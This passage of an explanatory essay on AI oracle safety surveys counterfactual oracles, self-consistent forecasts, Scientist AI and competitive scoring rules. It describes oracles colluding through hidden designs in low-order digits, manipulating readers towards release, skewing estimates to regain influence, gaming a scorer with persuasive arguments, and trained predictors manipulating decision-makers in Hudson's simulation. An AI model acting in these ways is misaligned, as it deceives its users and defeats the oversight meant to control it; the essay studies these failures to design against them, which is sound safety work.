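In Wei Dai's other version, the oracle suspects it is in a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation might let everything proceed normally until a chosen moment, then reward an answer that would give them control of the real world. A real oracle that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would give the same answer. The formula still applies, with $q$ as the probability the oracle assigns to being in such a simulation.

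Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to assign zero probability to these worlds. Ofer replied that the simulators could include the same instruction in their simulation, and that a trained system may not follow an instruction about what to believe. Nobody knows whether a trained oracle would take such possibilities seriously. If the oracle gave them only a small probability, capping and rounding its numerical answers would limit the damage, but there is no similar limit for free text.

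### Cooperation between oracles

Armstrong argued in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* (2019) that two counterfactual oracles could defeat the design by helping each other. Each would hide in its answer the design of an AI that rewards the other. They could put it in the least important digits, where it would cost them very little accuracy. Call the oracles A and B:

| | People read B's answer | B's answer is erased |
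|---|---|---|
| People read A's answer | Neither oracle earns anything | The AI from A's answer rewards B |
| A's answer is erased | The AI from B's answer rewards A | The program scores both answers normally |

Suppose B includes its half of the deal, and the AI will reward A only if A has done the same. A can earn a reward only when its own answer is erased. In 99% of those cases people read B's answer and build the AI, which gives A an extra reward $G$ for having cooperated. In the other 1% both answers are erased and A loses a small amount $c$ of accuracy. Cooperating is better for A if

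$$0.99\,G > 0.01\,c,$$

which is almost certain to be true when $c$ is tiny. If B answers honestly, though, no AI exists to reward A, and A does best by answering honestly too. The two oracles could therefore settle on either honesty or cooperation.

The oracles might choose to cooperate without communicating. A superrational agent expects others who reason as it does to reach the same conclusion, so it picks the choice that would be best if they all made it. In acausal trade, each side does its part because it predicts that the other will. There was a similar worry about Christiano's copies, but they had to accept punishment to cooperate, while these oracles give up only a little accuracy.

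Building a single oracle may not help. A comment under *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* points out that an oracle only needs to suspect that others exist, because it could design an AI that searches for them and rewards any that would have cooperated.

Armstrong considered requiring oracles to use causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes. Two such oracles would not make this trade. But other organisations might build oracles that use a different theory, such as functional decision theory, where an agent also considers how its choice is connected to the choices of agents that predict or resemble it. If B uses this theory, it can commit to the harmful answer. A causal oracle that knows about the commitment then does best by giving a harmful answer too.

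In his proposed remedy, the oracle reasons in two steps. It first assumes that its own answer will be a fixed default, such as a blank, and works out what every other oracle would do in that case. It then treats their answers as settled and chooses its own best answer. B gets nothing in return from a blank, so B should answer honestly, and A's best response is then to answer honestly too.

Armstrong admits that B could pretend its harmful answer was inevitable, and that A would have to detect the pretence. An oracle with this way of reasoning would also want to replace itself with one that reasons differently. Training might not produce such an oracle at all. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal reasoners by default, but note that a clever oracle that doesn't reason causally would give the same answers in training. The scenario requires oracles that can predict each other's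 reasoning in detail, so it is mainly a concern for the superintelligent oracles that the design is supposed to make safe.

### Adding a short answer list

A counterfactual oracle can also have a short answer list, which limits the harm it can do if one of the six assumptions fails. Let $f$ now be the probability that an assumption fails and gives the oracle a reason to do harm. Assume pessimistically that an oracle writing free text would then always succeed, so the risk is about $f$. With a list $L$ on which each entry has at most a probability $p$ of being harmful, the risk is at most

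$$f\,|L|\,p + (1 - f)\,p.$$

The first term covers a hostile oracle that picks the worst entry. The second covers an honest oracle whose best answer happens to be harmful, assuming that the best answer is no more likely to be harmful than any other. If $f$ is 5%, the list has 32 entries and $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Design | Limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle writing free text | About 5% |
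| List of 32 answers, scored after people read them | 0.32% |
| Counterfactual oracle with the same list | 0.026% |

The calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, although a careless team could easily get both wrong.

The counterfactual reward gives an oracle a reason to tell the truth, because the oracle is rewarded only for accuracy during erasures. This helps with dangers that a list of allowed answers can't prevent, such as a false "yes" that puts the valley below the dam at risk. The reward also discourages low-bandwidth oracles from assembling a dangerous message one piece at a time, because the message can work only if people read it, and no oracle is rewarded in rounds when people read the answers.

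Operators might therefore ask twenty questions in a row, each with 32 possible answers, and stop at the first erasure. With a 1% erasure rate, they would have an 82% chance of getting every answer. But the twenty answers together could carry 100 bits, so the $|L| \cdot p$ bound would no longer offer any protection if the oracles had a reason to do harm.

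## Which questions a counterfactual oracle can usefully answer

The counterfactual reward limits what people can usefully ask, because the oracle has a reason to answer well only if the scoring program can learn the truth during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require questions specified completely enough for a program to judge the answers by itself. A program can check the answer to "What profit will the company publish next quarter?" against the published figure, but no such figure answers "Is this company well run?"

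### Finding out the truth during an erasure

Some questions have clear answers that nobody will learn without effort. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. Suppose a hospital asks about a new drug, the draw erases the answer, and the hospital then shelves the drug. The program can't score the answer because there is no result to compare it with. An oracle that expects this has no reason to answer carefully, so the answers the hospital reads in ordinary rounds are worthless. To make them informative, the hospital must test the drug whenever the draw erases an answer, even if its doctors think the drug is hopeless.

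This could still be a bargain. If the erasure rate is $r$, finding out the truth costs $C$ and losing an answer costs $V$, the average cost of asking a question is

$$r\,(C + V).$$

With a $5 million trial and a 1% erasure rate, the hospital spends an average of $50,000 on trials for each drug it asks about.

Choosing among many options is harder. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines funders faced with a million research projects. They commit that, if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare the results. The oracle names the team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently. One entrant extended this to any list of possible answers. When the oracle's answer is erased, people try a randomly chosen option, and the oracle earns that option's score only if it named the same one.

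A perfect maximiser would still name the best option, but a system that learns from experience would get almost no feedback. With 1,000 options and a 1% erasure rate, the oracle's choice and the random draw would match during an erasure about once in 100,000 rounds. A better question is how well each of the 1,000 options would do if people tried it. The program can then score the forecast for whichever option the draw selects, so every erasure produces a score.

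### What erasures cost

At a 1% scoring rate, people ask about 100 questions for each score. In the last quarter of 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament in which AI systems competed on 402 questions about real events. A separate 1% draw for each question would have produced about four scores, and at that pace it would take 62 years to collect 1,000. A single draw for each quarter's whole batch would produce the same number of scores on average, but they would arrive all at once, about every 25 years.

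Long-range questions are worse because their answers take longer to score. If a pension fund asks a new ten-year question every week, it waits about two years on average for the first erasure and another ten years for the score. Until then, it has no evidence from erased rounds of how well the oracle answers such questions.

Raising the erasure rate to 10% would produce scores ten times as fast, but one answer in ten would go unread. Developers could instead train the oracle on old records first and use erasures mainly to keep it up to date. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an essay on counterfactual oversight, Paul Christiano suggests consulting a person on only 0.001% of decisions. He argues that a sophisticated system would need few direct examples because it could draw on its other knowledge of people. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer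 that the speaker would object to dropping them, without having seen many examples of dropped boxes. Weaker systems would need more examples, though many similar systems could share them.

### Facts that don't respond to forecasts

For many questions, such as when the next large earthquake will happen or what an old dataset contains, reading the answer doesn't change the outcome. The forecast for a world where nobody reads the answer is then also correct for the real world. Heitzig wants oracles to give sets of probabilities when their answers affect outcomes, but he proves that his method returns the ordinary single probability in cases like these.

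Erasures are still useful for these questions, because they remove the oracle's reason to write a message that leads to its release.

### Warnings

Suppose officials deciding whether to evacuate ask how many people will drown in next week's flood. They want to know what will happen if they do nothing. A forecast of 200 deaths is useful even if the evacuation succeeds and nobody drowns.

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but people may take precautions anyway. If officials ask how many people a flood will kill in a valley that would be evacuated on the weather service's own warning, the correct forecast is close to zero. Officials who take that figure as reassurance might cancel the evacuation that made it correct. They should ask how high the river will rise, because warnings don't affect its height.

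The oracle may also fail to forecast the worst disasters. Wei Dai, who entered several warning schemes in *Contest*, pointed out that an oracle has no reason to predict a disaster that would destroy its scoring program. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing, made up of a 4% chance of a failure that destroys the program and a 6% chance of one that doesn't. The program gives a score only if it survives, so the oracle's best forecast is

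$$\frac{0.10 - 0.04}{1 - 0.04} = 6.25\%.$$

If every dam failure destroyed the program, the best forecast would be zero. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the program far from the valley, but no location is safe from a global catastrophe. Another participant suggested rewarding the oracle at once as if the disaster had happened, then correcting the reward later if the program survived. Wei Dai replied that a trained oracle would still learn only from rounds that the program survived. But he saw some value in forecasts of failed attacks on the oracle, because they would warn that an attack might succeed.

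### The wrong world

Counterfactual oracles do badly when readers want to know what will happen after they have read the forecast. Heitzig objects that a question beginning "assuming I never learn this answer" rests on a false premise, because the person asking intends to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the forecast can be wrong about what happens after they read it. Armstrong had already conceded in *Contest* that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us".

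The objection is correct for these questions, which may be common. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people completed the same choice task five times while an AI predicted their choices. After each round they learned the prediction and the outcome. The AI's method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to the predictions. An oracle that forecast their choices as if they would never see a prediction would have missed this change.

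The size of the error depends on how strongly readers react. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, a public forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. A single investor who reads the forecast privately and buys a few shares would hardly change the profit, so the forecast would be nearly right. Limiting who reads an answer therefore makes it more accurate, but a central bank that has to publish its forecasts can't do this.

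People can avoid the problem by rephrasing some questions. A shop that wants to know next month's sales can ask what they would be if it cut prices by 10%. As with the drug, the shop must cut prices in some of the erased rounds.

A reader can also ask what would happen if somebody announced a particular forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues proposed this kind of question for training. Bengio and colleagues responded to the problem similarly in 2026. They treat the released answer as an action whose effects the system can predict, and they don't use its actual effects as feedback in the same training run. Developers who later observe those effects may add them to the data for a new run.

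A counterfactual oracle could learn to answer such questions if, during erasures, a program published a random number in place of the oracle's forecast. For the fictional company whose baseline profit is 6, publishing 2 would lead to a profit of 5.4, and publishing 10 would lead to 10.2. But investors would occasionally act on a made-up forecast, and if they knew this, they might trust all the forecasts a little less. Knowing how people would react to each number also doesn't determine which number to publish.

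### The $1,000 contest

Armstrong's 2019 contest tested whether people could find useful questions within these limits. He offered $350 each for the best question for a counterfactual oracle and the best for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entries closed on 31 August. After reading the first entries, he added that entrants must say how long each episode would last and how to calculate the reward by its end. Many entries still didn't meet this requirement. One participant wanted to ask "What is good?", and another replied that somebody would have to define "good" before anyone could score the answer.

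These entries for a counterfactual oracle came closer:

| What the oracle provides | What happens during an erasure | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| The best posts on a research forum in a future period | Members write and vote as usual | Similarity to the most popular posts |
| The votes of a citizens' assembly on a proposed law | The assembly meets and votes | The number of votes the oracle got wrong |
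| A program that predicts how long mice with cancer will live | A computer runs it on 100 old cases | Its accuracy and its length |
| A proof of a famous theorem | Proof-checking software reads it | Whether the proof is valid |

The mouse entry is especially practical because the results are five years old, so nobody has to wait for a score. Rewarding short programs also discourages the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. The proof entry gets a score quickly too, but the oracle can choose among valid proofs unless shorter ones score higher.

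Another entrant proposed having the oracle predict a message from the user's future self. The user promises that if the oracle stays silent, they will wait a week and then write the message that would have been most useful to them at the start. In the 99% of rounds when the oracle answers, the user gets advice based on the coming week's events, which might include scientific papers or the location of a disaster.

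The same entrant, who used the name cousin_it, warned against relaying messages from further ahead. If next week's user also receives a message from the week after, and so on, a chain of 52 weekly messages would reach a year into the future. A hostile AI that appeared at any point in that year could insert a message that the chain would carry back to the present. Participants in the discussion concluded that, after an erasure, people should stop using oracles for the length of the erased question's time horizon. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that appears within the first week could still write that week's message.

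Wei Dai suggested using repeated predictions to prepare for a political debate. The oracle predicts the transcript, the candidate studies it, and the oracle predicts the debate again. They continue until the candidate consistently wins the predicted debates or an erasure occurs. Each new prediction reflects what the candidate learned from the earlier ones, which partly answers the wrong-world objection. Ten predictions in a row have a 90% chance of avoiding an erasure.

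A chain of low-bandwidth oracles could also design a faster processor. Each oracle would add one piece of advice from a list. At the first erasure, engineers would build a processor from the advice so far and measure its performance. A chain of 100 answers has only a 37% chance of finishing. The entry also doesn't mention that each oracle gains only if its own piece helps immediately, so it would reject a change that slows the processor at first but makes a much better design possible three steps later.

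In Evan Hubinger's entry, people would answer hard questions during erasures while putting smaller questions to the oracle. A language model would then compare each person's answer with the oracle's. Another participant found that the oracle could cheat by answering every question with an argument that persuades the reader to repeat it. Whenever a person consulted the oracle and then repeated its argument, the two answers would match perfectly.

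Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for his group of entries. Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Wei Dai proposed having the oracle name a place to search for evidence of a serious crime, and William_S proposed having it pick the most useful line of criticism of a safety plan. Smaller awards went to cousin_it ($150) for discovering the message-chain problem, Hubinger ($50) for his idea, Christiano ($50) for criticising it, and two others ($25 each).

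### How much work this could cover

An oracle that predicts human work could save a lot of time. A team that needs a month to write a report would write one of every hundred it requests and get the other 99 immediately. But the predicted reports would be only about as good as the team's own.

Scoring is a bigger difficulty. A program can compare two texts, but similarity is a poor measure of whether an argument is right. Suppose the team is equally likely to recommend a bridge or a tunnel. The oracle may score best with a vague report that resembles both, just as its best forecast is 5 million for a company equally likely to make nothing or 10 million. Unrestricted text could also carry a harmful message if any of the design's safety assumptions fails.

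Counterfactual oracles are best suited to forecasting things that organisations already measure, such as hospital admissions, crop yields or machine breakdowns. The true figures arrive within days or months, a large organisation has thousands of such questions, and a trusted program can cap and round the answers. Ordinary statistical software already makes many of these forecasts and has no incentive to manipulate anyone, so a counterfactual oracle is worth using only if a much more capable system would forecast much better.

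The design is least useful for decisions that people make only once. A government choosing a constitution can't try a random alternative during an erasure and start again. It also can't use a long conversation with the oracle to work out what to ask, because Armstrong's rules exclude such conversations.

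## Predictions that must hold after people read them

A counterfactual oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its answer, which is the wrong world for a reader who wants to know what will happen next. That reader needs a self-consistent answer, a prediction that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. If $g(p)$ is the chance of an event once somebody has announced the probability $p$, a self-consistent answer satisfies

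$$g(p) = p.$$

At least one self-consistent answer exists if small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the chance. The chance always stays between 0% and 100%, so as the announcement goes from 0% to 100%, it must equal the resulting chance at some point. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved results of this kind in 1954. If people react abruptly, there may be no self-consistent answer, as in the Covid-19 example where officials act only on forecasts above 50%.

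More often, the problem is that a question has several self-consistent answers. In Heitzig's full version of the startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and the self-consistent answers are 10%, 80% and 90%. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to 31%, and announcing 31% lowers it to 23%. If the oracle keeps correcting itself, its forecast settles at 10%. A forecast that starts at 79% also falls to 10%, while one that starts anywhere above 80% settles at 90%, so the 80% forecast holds only if it is exact.

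Under squared error, 10% and 90% score better than 80% because part of the penalty comes from real uncertainty about the company. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes subtracting an estimate of this part, which leaves only the gap between forecast and result. The oracle then gains nothing by making the company more predictable. But all three self-consistent answers now have a perfect expected score, so the oracle can still choose among them. Estimating the uncertainty also requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a startup provides only one.

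Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle forecast a world where people read the forecasts of a simpler oracle, which always gives the same fixed probabilities. If the simpler oracle always gave 40%, the forecast for the founder would be 31%. This method gives a single answer without searching for a self-consistent one, but the answer is wrong once she and her investors read it, because the chance then falls to 23%.

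### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule that people choose before asking any questions. Let $f(C)$ be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set $C$. When $C$ contains a single number, $f$ is the same as $g$. The baseline is $f(\varnothing)$, the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, which is 40%.

The requirement that the resulting chance be one of the values in the set is too weak. The sets {10%} and {90%} both satisfy it but share no values, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0% to 100% also satisfies it, whatever the question.

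The requirement also ignores what readers do with a set. An investor who hears "10% or 90%" may decide to believe the 90% and act on that alone. Heitzig therefore considers every part of the set that a reader might adopt, and collects the chances that would result:

$$F(C) = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

He calls $C$ strongly self-consistent if $F(C) = C$. The result is then in the set whichever part of the answer readers act on, and every value in the set would result from readers acting on some part of the answer.

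A smallest set of this kind always exists. A larger set has more parts, so $F$ can only add values when $C$ grows. A set is sealed if it contains the reaction to each of its parts. The full range is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists. The core is the set of values that all sealed sets share. Any part of the core is also a part of every sealed set, so the reaction to it lies in all of them, and the core is therefore sealed. Every value in the core is a reaction to one of its parts, because removing all the values that weren't would leave a smaller sealed set, and the core is the smallest. The core therefore satisfies $F(C) = C$, and every other solution contains it. This is the Knaster–Tarski theorem applied to sets of probabilities. The empty set is a part of every set, so the reaction to it, the 40% baseline, belongs to every solution, and the core is never empty.

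A program can build the set from below. Heitzig assumes that a wide answer unsettles the founder and pulls her chances towards the baseline. If $m$ is the midpoint of the announced range and $w$ its width,

$$f(C) = (1 - 0.6\,w)\,g(m) + 0.6\,w \times 0.4.$$

The program starts with a set containing only the baseline, 40%. Announcing 40% leads to 31%, so the program adds 31% to the set. This creates two new subsets. Announcing 31% alone leads to 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" leads to 27%, so the program adds both results. The number of subsets grows so fast that the set can go from one value to as many as 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 in successive steps.

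On a fine grid of probabilities, the result contains every grid value from 10% to about 26% and isolated values between there and 40%. It excludes the optimistic answers, 80% and 90%. The baseline lies below the 80% threshold, so the process moves down to 10% and never reaches them.

Heitzig's alternative treats the self-consistent answers evenly. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline as well as 10%, 80% and 90%. In this example, that set is the whole interval from 10% to 90%.

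### The interval from baseline to equilibrium

A block with a trail of loose points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. He proves that the answer then has a simple form under two conditions. The function $g$ must be continuous and never decrease, so that a higher forecast never lowers the chance. And announcing several values together must never produce a result outside the range that those values would produce one at a time. If $a$ is the baseline and $p^*$ is the limit of the sequence $a, g(a), g(g(a)), \dots$, the smallest self-consistent interval is

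$$[\min(a, p^*),\ \max(a, p^*)].$$

The interval runs from the forecast a counterfactual oracle would give to the value where forecasts would settle if people kept reading them and asking again. For the fictional company with a baseline profit of 6, it runs from 6 to 10.5. A program needs to calculate only one sequence of numbers, instead of the reactions to thousands of sets.

The founder's interval runs from 10% to 40%. Her reactions break the second condition near the top of the scale. Announcing "95% to 100%" leads to a 92.7% chance, while announcing the two ends separately would lead to 93.3% and 95%. This doesn't change the answer, because no announcement within the 10% to 40% interval leads outside it.

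If the program rounds both ends outwards to whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, so an answer can carry at most about 12.3 bits. The rule still leaves the oracle no free choice if its estimates of people's reactions are honest.

### What a fixed rule leaves open

The founder may find these answers disappointing. "Between 10% and 40%" gives her some guidance, but "between 10% and 90%" hardly any. The rules also lead to different futures for her company, which Heitzig's formula makes it possible to calculate:

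| Rule | Answer | Chance of success once announced |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set | 10% to 26%, and scattered values up to 40% | About 22% |
| Smallest interval | 10% to 40% | About 22% |
| Smallest set with all self-consistent answers | 10% to 90% | About 41% |

Choosing the even-handed rule nearly doubles her chances. Heitzig regards the choice of rule as a real decision and leaves it open. Whoever sets the rule now has the influence that the oracle would have had. That is a clear improvement if they set one rule for every question in advance, because they then can't adjust it to favour a particular company.

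Heitzig rejects reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable answer, because repeated forecasts may lead elsewhere. If the baseline were 60%, the nearest stable answer would be 90%, but repeated forecasts would lead down to 10%. The oracle would then report "60% to 90%" even though the company was heading for 10%.

The hardest practical problem is estimating $f$. This requires predicting how people would react to hundreds of possible answers, but the oracle gives only one, so only one reaction can be observed. Erasures would help estimate the baseline, but the oracle would have to guess the rest from similar questions.

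A hostile oracle could also use these estimates to regain its influence. Suppose the true baseline is 79%, just below the threshold, so the correct interval is 10% to 79%. If the oracle puts the baseline at 81%, the interval becomes 81% to 90%. An error of two percentage points, which would be hard to detect, has turned a gloomy answer into an encouraging one.

Heitzig's design is meant to remove the incentive for this. One network predicts reactions and is scored only on accuracy, while a separate search program turns the predictions into a set. No learning signal passes from the search back to the network, so training doesn't reward the network for the search's result.

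### Scientist AI and training without consequences

Bengio and colleagues divide their Scientist AI in a similar way, but they keep single-number answers. A trained network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, including what would happen if the system released a given answer. Ordinary code around it, called the Scaffold, selects the answer to release. In the founder's case, the Predictor's estimates would show that 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if released. The Scaffold would choose among them using written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no answer would be correct once released, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

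Such a criterion openly favours some outcomes over others, which Heitzig's rule is meant to avoid. He offers his rule as a candidate for this step, but notes that it gives a set of answers, while the Scaffold releases only one.

The Scaffold also withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so an answer that increases the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by about 1.1.

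To keep the Predictor from developing preferences of its own, the developers must never let the consequences of its released answers affect its training. This rule covers indirect influence as well as direct rewards. Suppose the developers have saved two versions of the network, one that tends to forecast 90% and one that tends to forecast 80%. Both forecasts are correct whenever people read them, but the first has the smaller expected penalty. If the developers kept the version with the better record after release, they would be selecting for forecasts that make the world predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow them to choose between versions only on data fixed beforehand.

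They call this property consequence-invariance and define it through symmetry. If two futures are equally likely in advance, swapping them should not change how training affects a predictor. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore make the marker drift to +10, with every forecast correct, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

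A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't do this. If it forecasts 75% at +5, it must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the marker away from +10. It could still steer the marker to zero, because zero stays the same when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also acknowledge that the property is difficult to verify by testing a system from outside.

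### What the safety theorem covers

Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the Scaffold's check in place. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training,

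$$\Pr[\text{dangerous}] \le C \times R.$$

The proof takes a few lines, so the strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper argues that $R$ is small because serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a chatbot harms 100 people only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

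This number is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number is probably far too optimistic, because a network that has learned one false generalisation, such as that flattery is harmless, could approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The argument for a small $C$ is that training doesn't reward danger, so it would favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. Neither $C$ nor $R$ can be calculated for a real system. Researchers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that $R$ is small.

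The argument also needs the ideal Predictor, the one that training aims for, to be safe. Each answer it released might add only a little risk, but a thousand answers could together add too much. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate condition that developers have to check. They do not cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or training data chosen to cause harm.

The theorem has two other limits that matter especially for oracles. First, it concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it offers little assurance to the families below the dam, who could drown because of one false "yes", or to the founder, whose company's fate depends on one number. Second, it covers only one Predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that making a model ignore the direct effects of its own predictions seems insufficient, because those predictions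 can have indirect effects through other AI systems.

### Making predictors compete

Readers who are deciding what to do can ask for a conditional forecast for each option, like the pair of forecasts about social distancing. But an oracle can still gain by influencing the decision.

Suppose a charity can run one of two programmes and will choose whichever has the higher forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. If the oracle forecasts honestly, the charity picks the first programme, and the oracle's expected penalty under squared error is 0.25. If the oracle falsely puts the first programme at 20%, the charity picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty drops to 0.1875. The first programme is not run, so the false forecast is never scored. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can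 solve this problem for a single predictor if the reader always takes the option that looks best.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves it with two or more predictors. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. For each option, the charity believes the most favourable forecast. With two predictors, A and B, who both give the correct 25% for the second programme, the expected scores are:

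| Forecasts for the first programme | Programme chosen | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | First | 0 | 0 |
| A says 20%, B says 50% | First | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Both say 20% | Second | 0 | 0 |

Steering the charity to an easier question no longer helps a predictor, because the question becomes easier for its rival too. If both say 20%, the arrangement is unstable because either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating doesn't help either, since a predictor that put the second programme at 90% would get the charity to choose it but would then lose 0.42 to an honest rival.

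Hudson proves that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the charity chooses the best option and every forecast for that option is honest. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes the same and all predictors the same, only zero-sum scoring achieves this, so developers are unlikely to adopt such scoring by accident. Forecasts for the rejected options can still be somewhat wrong. A reader who wants those to be accurate too can sometimes choose an option at random, and the random choice only needs to include options that would be acceptable anyway.

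The method also works for long lists. The reader splits the options in half, asks for forecasts about each half, keeps the better one and repeats. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons.

The list has to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but doesn't say what he would order. A predictor could forecast that he won't enjoy his meal, which might lead him to order something cheap and make the forecast come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* states more generally that, if all one knows is which things can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only if the listed conditions cover every route from the forecast to the outcome. The founder could ask for one forecast that assumes her investors put in more money and another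 that assumes they don't. But if her staff also work harder after reading an encouraging forecast, the forecasts would have to specify whether they do.

Hudson tested the scoring rule in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose the action that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the training method account for how each forecast changed the decision, so a model that learned to manipulate would be rewarded.

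A model trained alone learned to manipulate the decision-maker. It steered decisions towards predictable actions, so it became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. This happened whether a model competed with an identical copy of itself or the two copies differed slightly because random parts of the network were switched off.

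In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that left out the forecast's effect on the decision. Hudson suspects that the competing versions led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The comparison is relevant to Scientist AI, which also relies on keeping such effects out of training, although its developers plan to do so from the start, not to correct a model that already manipulates.

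The simulation provides little evidence about predictors that can reason about each other. Two copies of a capable model might both predict 20% for the first programme, each expecting the other to do the same. Both would score zero, the same score they would get for telling the truth. They would therefore lose nothing by cooperating, whereas counterfactual oracles have to give up a little accuracy to cooperate.
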